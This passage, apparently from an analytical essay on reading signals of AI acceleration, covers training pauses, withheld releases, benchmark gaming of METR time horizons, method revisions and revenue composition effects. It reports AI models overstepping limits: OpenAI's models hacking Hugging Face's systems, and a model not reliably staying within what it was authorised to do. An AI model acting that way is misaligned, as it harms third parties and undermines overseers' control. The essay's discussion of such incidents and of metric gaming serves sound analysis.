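If the doubling time is four months, a four-month lead is equivalent to a factor of two, and an eight-month lead is equivalent to a factor of four.

### Pauses and withheld releases

Companies can also deliberately make adoption lag capability by holding back a finished model, which leaves them with capabilities that customers cannot use. A pause in training instead delays the development of better models.

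In 2026 OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In late September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited at most a couple of months for a newer model.

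Anthropic is now holding back new models too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

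A pause at one company does not stop the others. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. If customers can switch to a rival of similar quality, a pause at Anthropic will barely affect adoption, though it will leave a gap in any data series that tracks only Claude.

A general pause in releases would distort the public data more. Suppose the best public model has an 80% horizon of 12 hours, companies release nothing better for six months, and internal horizons keep doubling every four months. The public series stays flat and then jumps to 34 hours. An observer might take this for a stall followed by a breakthrough, although the underlying trend never changed. Adoption could follow the same pattern if firms that had been waiting all bought the new model at once. During a known pause, flat readings should therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

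Newman thinks that inertia, regulation and entrenched interests might similarly delay adoption until AI becomes radically superhuman, when people would have strong incentives to get round these barriers. If so, years of slow adoption would give little warning of an abrupt shift.

Limits on AI's role in research could slow the feedback loop. Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker. The internal models that METR studied finished training roughly six weeks apart. If each depended entirely on help from the one before, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a third, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it 2.4 to 3.1 times as long. The real delay would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models.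 But a fixed wait would take up more of the cycle as research sped up, which would prevent each cycle from taking half as long as the last.

Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown need an adjustment before anyone plans around them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that abrupt change has a probability of 47% without a long pause and 10% with one, and that a long pause has a probability of 30%. The overall probability is

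0.7 × 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.10 ≈ 36%

### Measures that become targets

A measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve the number itself. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this could happen to time horizons even if no company intends it. Much of the progress in 2025 was in horizons between one and four hours, a range where METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Their topics were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies already train their models to do. A company that bought training data on those topics could raise its models' time horizons without making them much better at anything else.

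A small gain in the overall success rate can accompany a much longer time horizon. One commenter points out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks overall and GPT-5 about 70%, yet the horizon for Opus 4.5 was about twice as long. METR staff who replied defended the broad exponential trend, which also appears when the curve is fitted in other ways. But someone who helped write METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

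Investors may reward a company whose research seems to be accelerating, while safety commitments and a legal speed limit would give it a reason to report slower progress. In November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its safety policy called for stronger security once progress doubled. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. This is a good reason to prefer outside assessments to a company's own summary, though it does not show that incentives affected the wording.

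The same thing can happen in a small firm. A sales team that earns a bonus for each qualified lead will probably start to count more leads as qualified. The firm can guard against this by keeping one measure that nobody is paid to improve, such as a private set of past jobs on which it tests each new agent. If public scores rise quickly and results on the private set barely change, the public scores deserve less weight.

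### Revisions that resemble changes of trend

Even a measure compiled in good faith can change abruptly when the method changes. METR's estimate for the same model, GPT-5, rose by 55% when METR changed its suite of tasks. Such changes will be frequent, because tests quickly become too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems now reach top scores within months on tests that were expected to challenge them for years. Anyone who relies on a test should choose its successor early and compare the two on the same models before switching.

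Forecasts can mix revisions with news in the same way. When the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in April 2026, it listed its reasons. Some were news, such as results for newly tested models. But the group had also switched to METR's new suite, and Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, lowering the requirement accounts for about six months of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. He may well have been right to lower it, but someone who sets thresholds in advance should record such changes separately from the evidence, or they could count the same impressive model twice.

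Growth in a total can also speed up without any of its parts growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate early in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

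In a hypothetical example, one company starts with revenue of $10 billion and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year.

| | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower-growing company | $10 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion | $270 billion |
| Faster-growing company | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
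| Total | $11 billion | $40 billion | $190 billion | $1,270 billion |
| Growth of the total | | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 6.7-fold |

Total customer spending really does accelerate in this example, but it will keep accelerating only if the second company can keep growing tenfold as it gets larger. So before counting faster growth in a total as evidence of abrupt change, an observer should check whether any single company, industry or kind of work has sped up.
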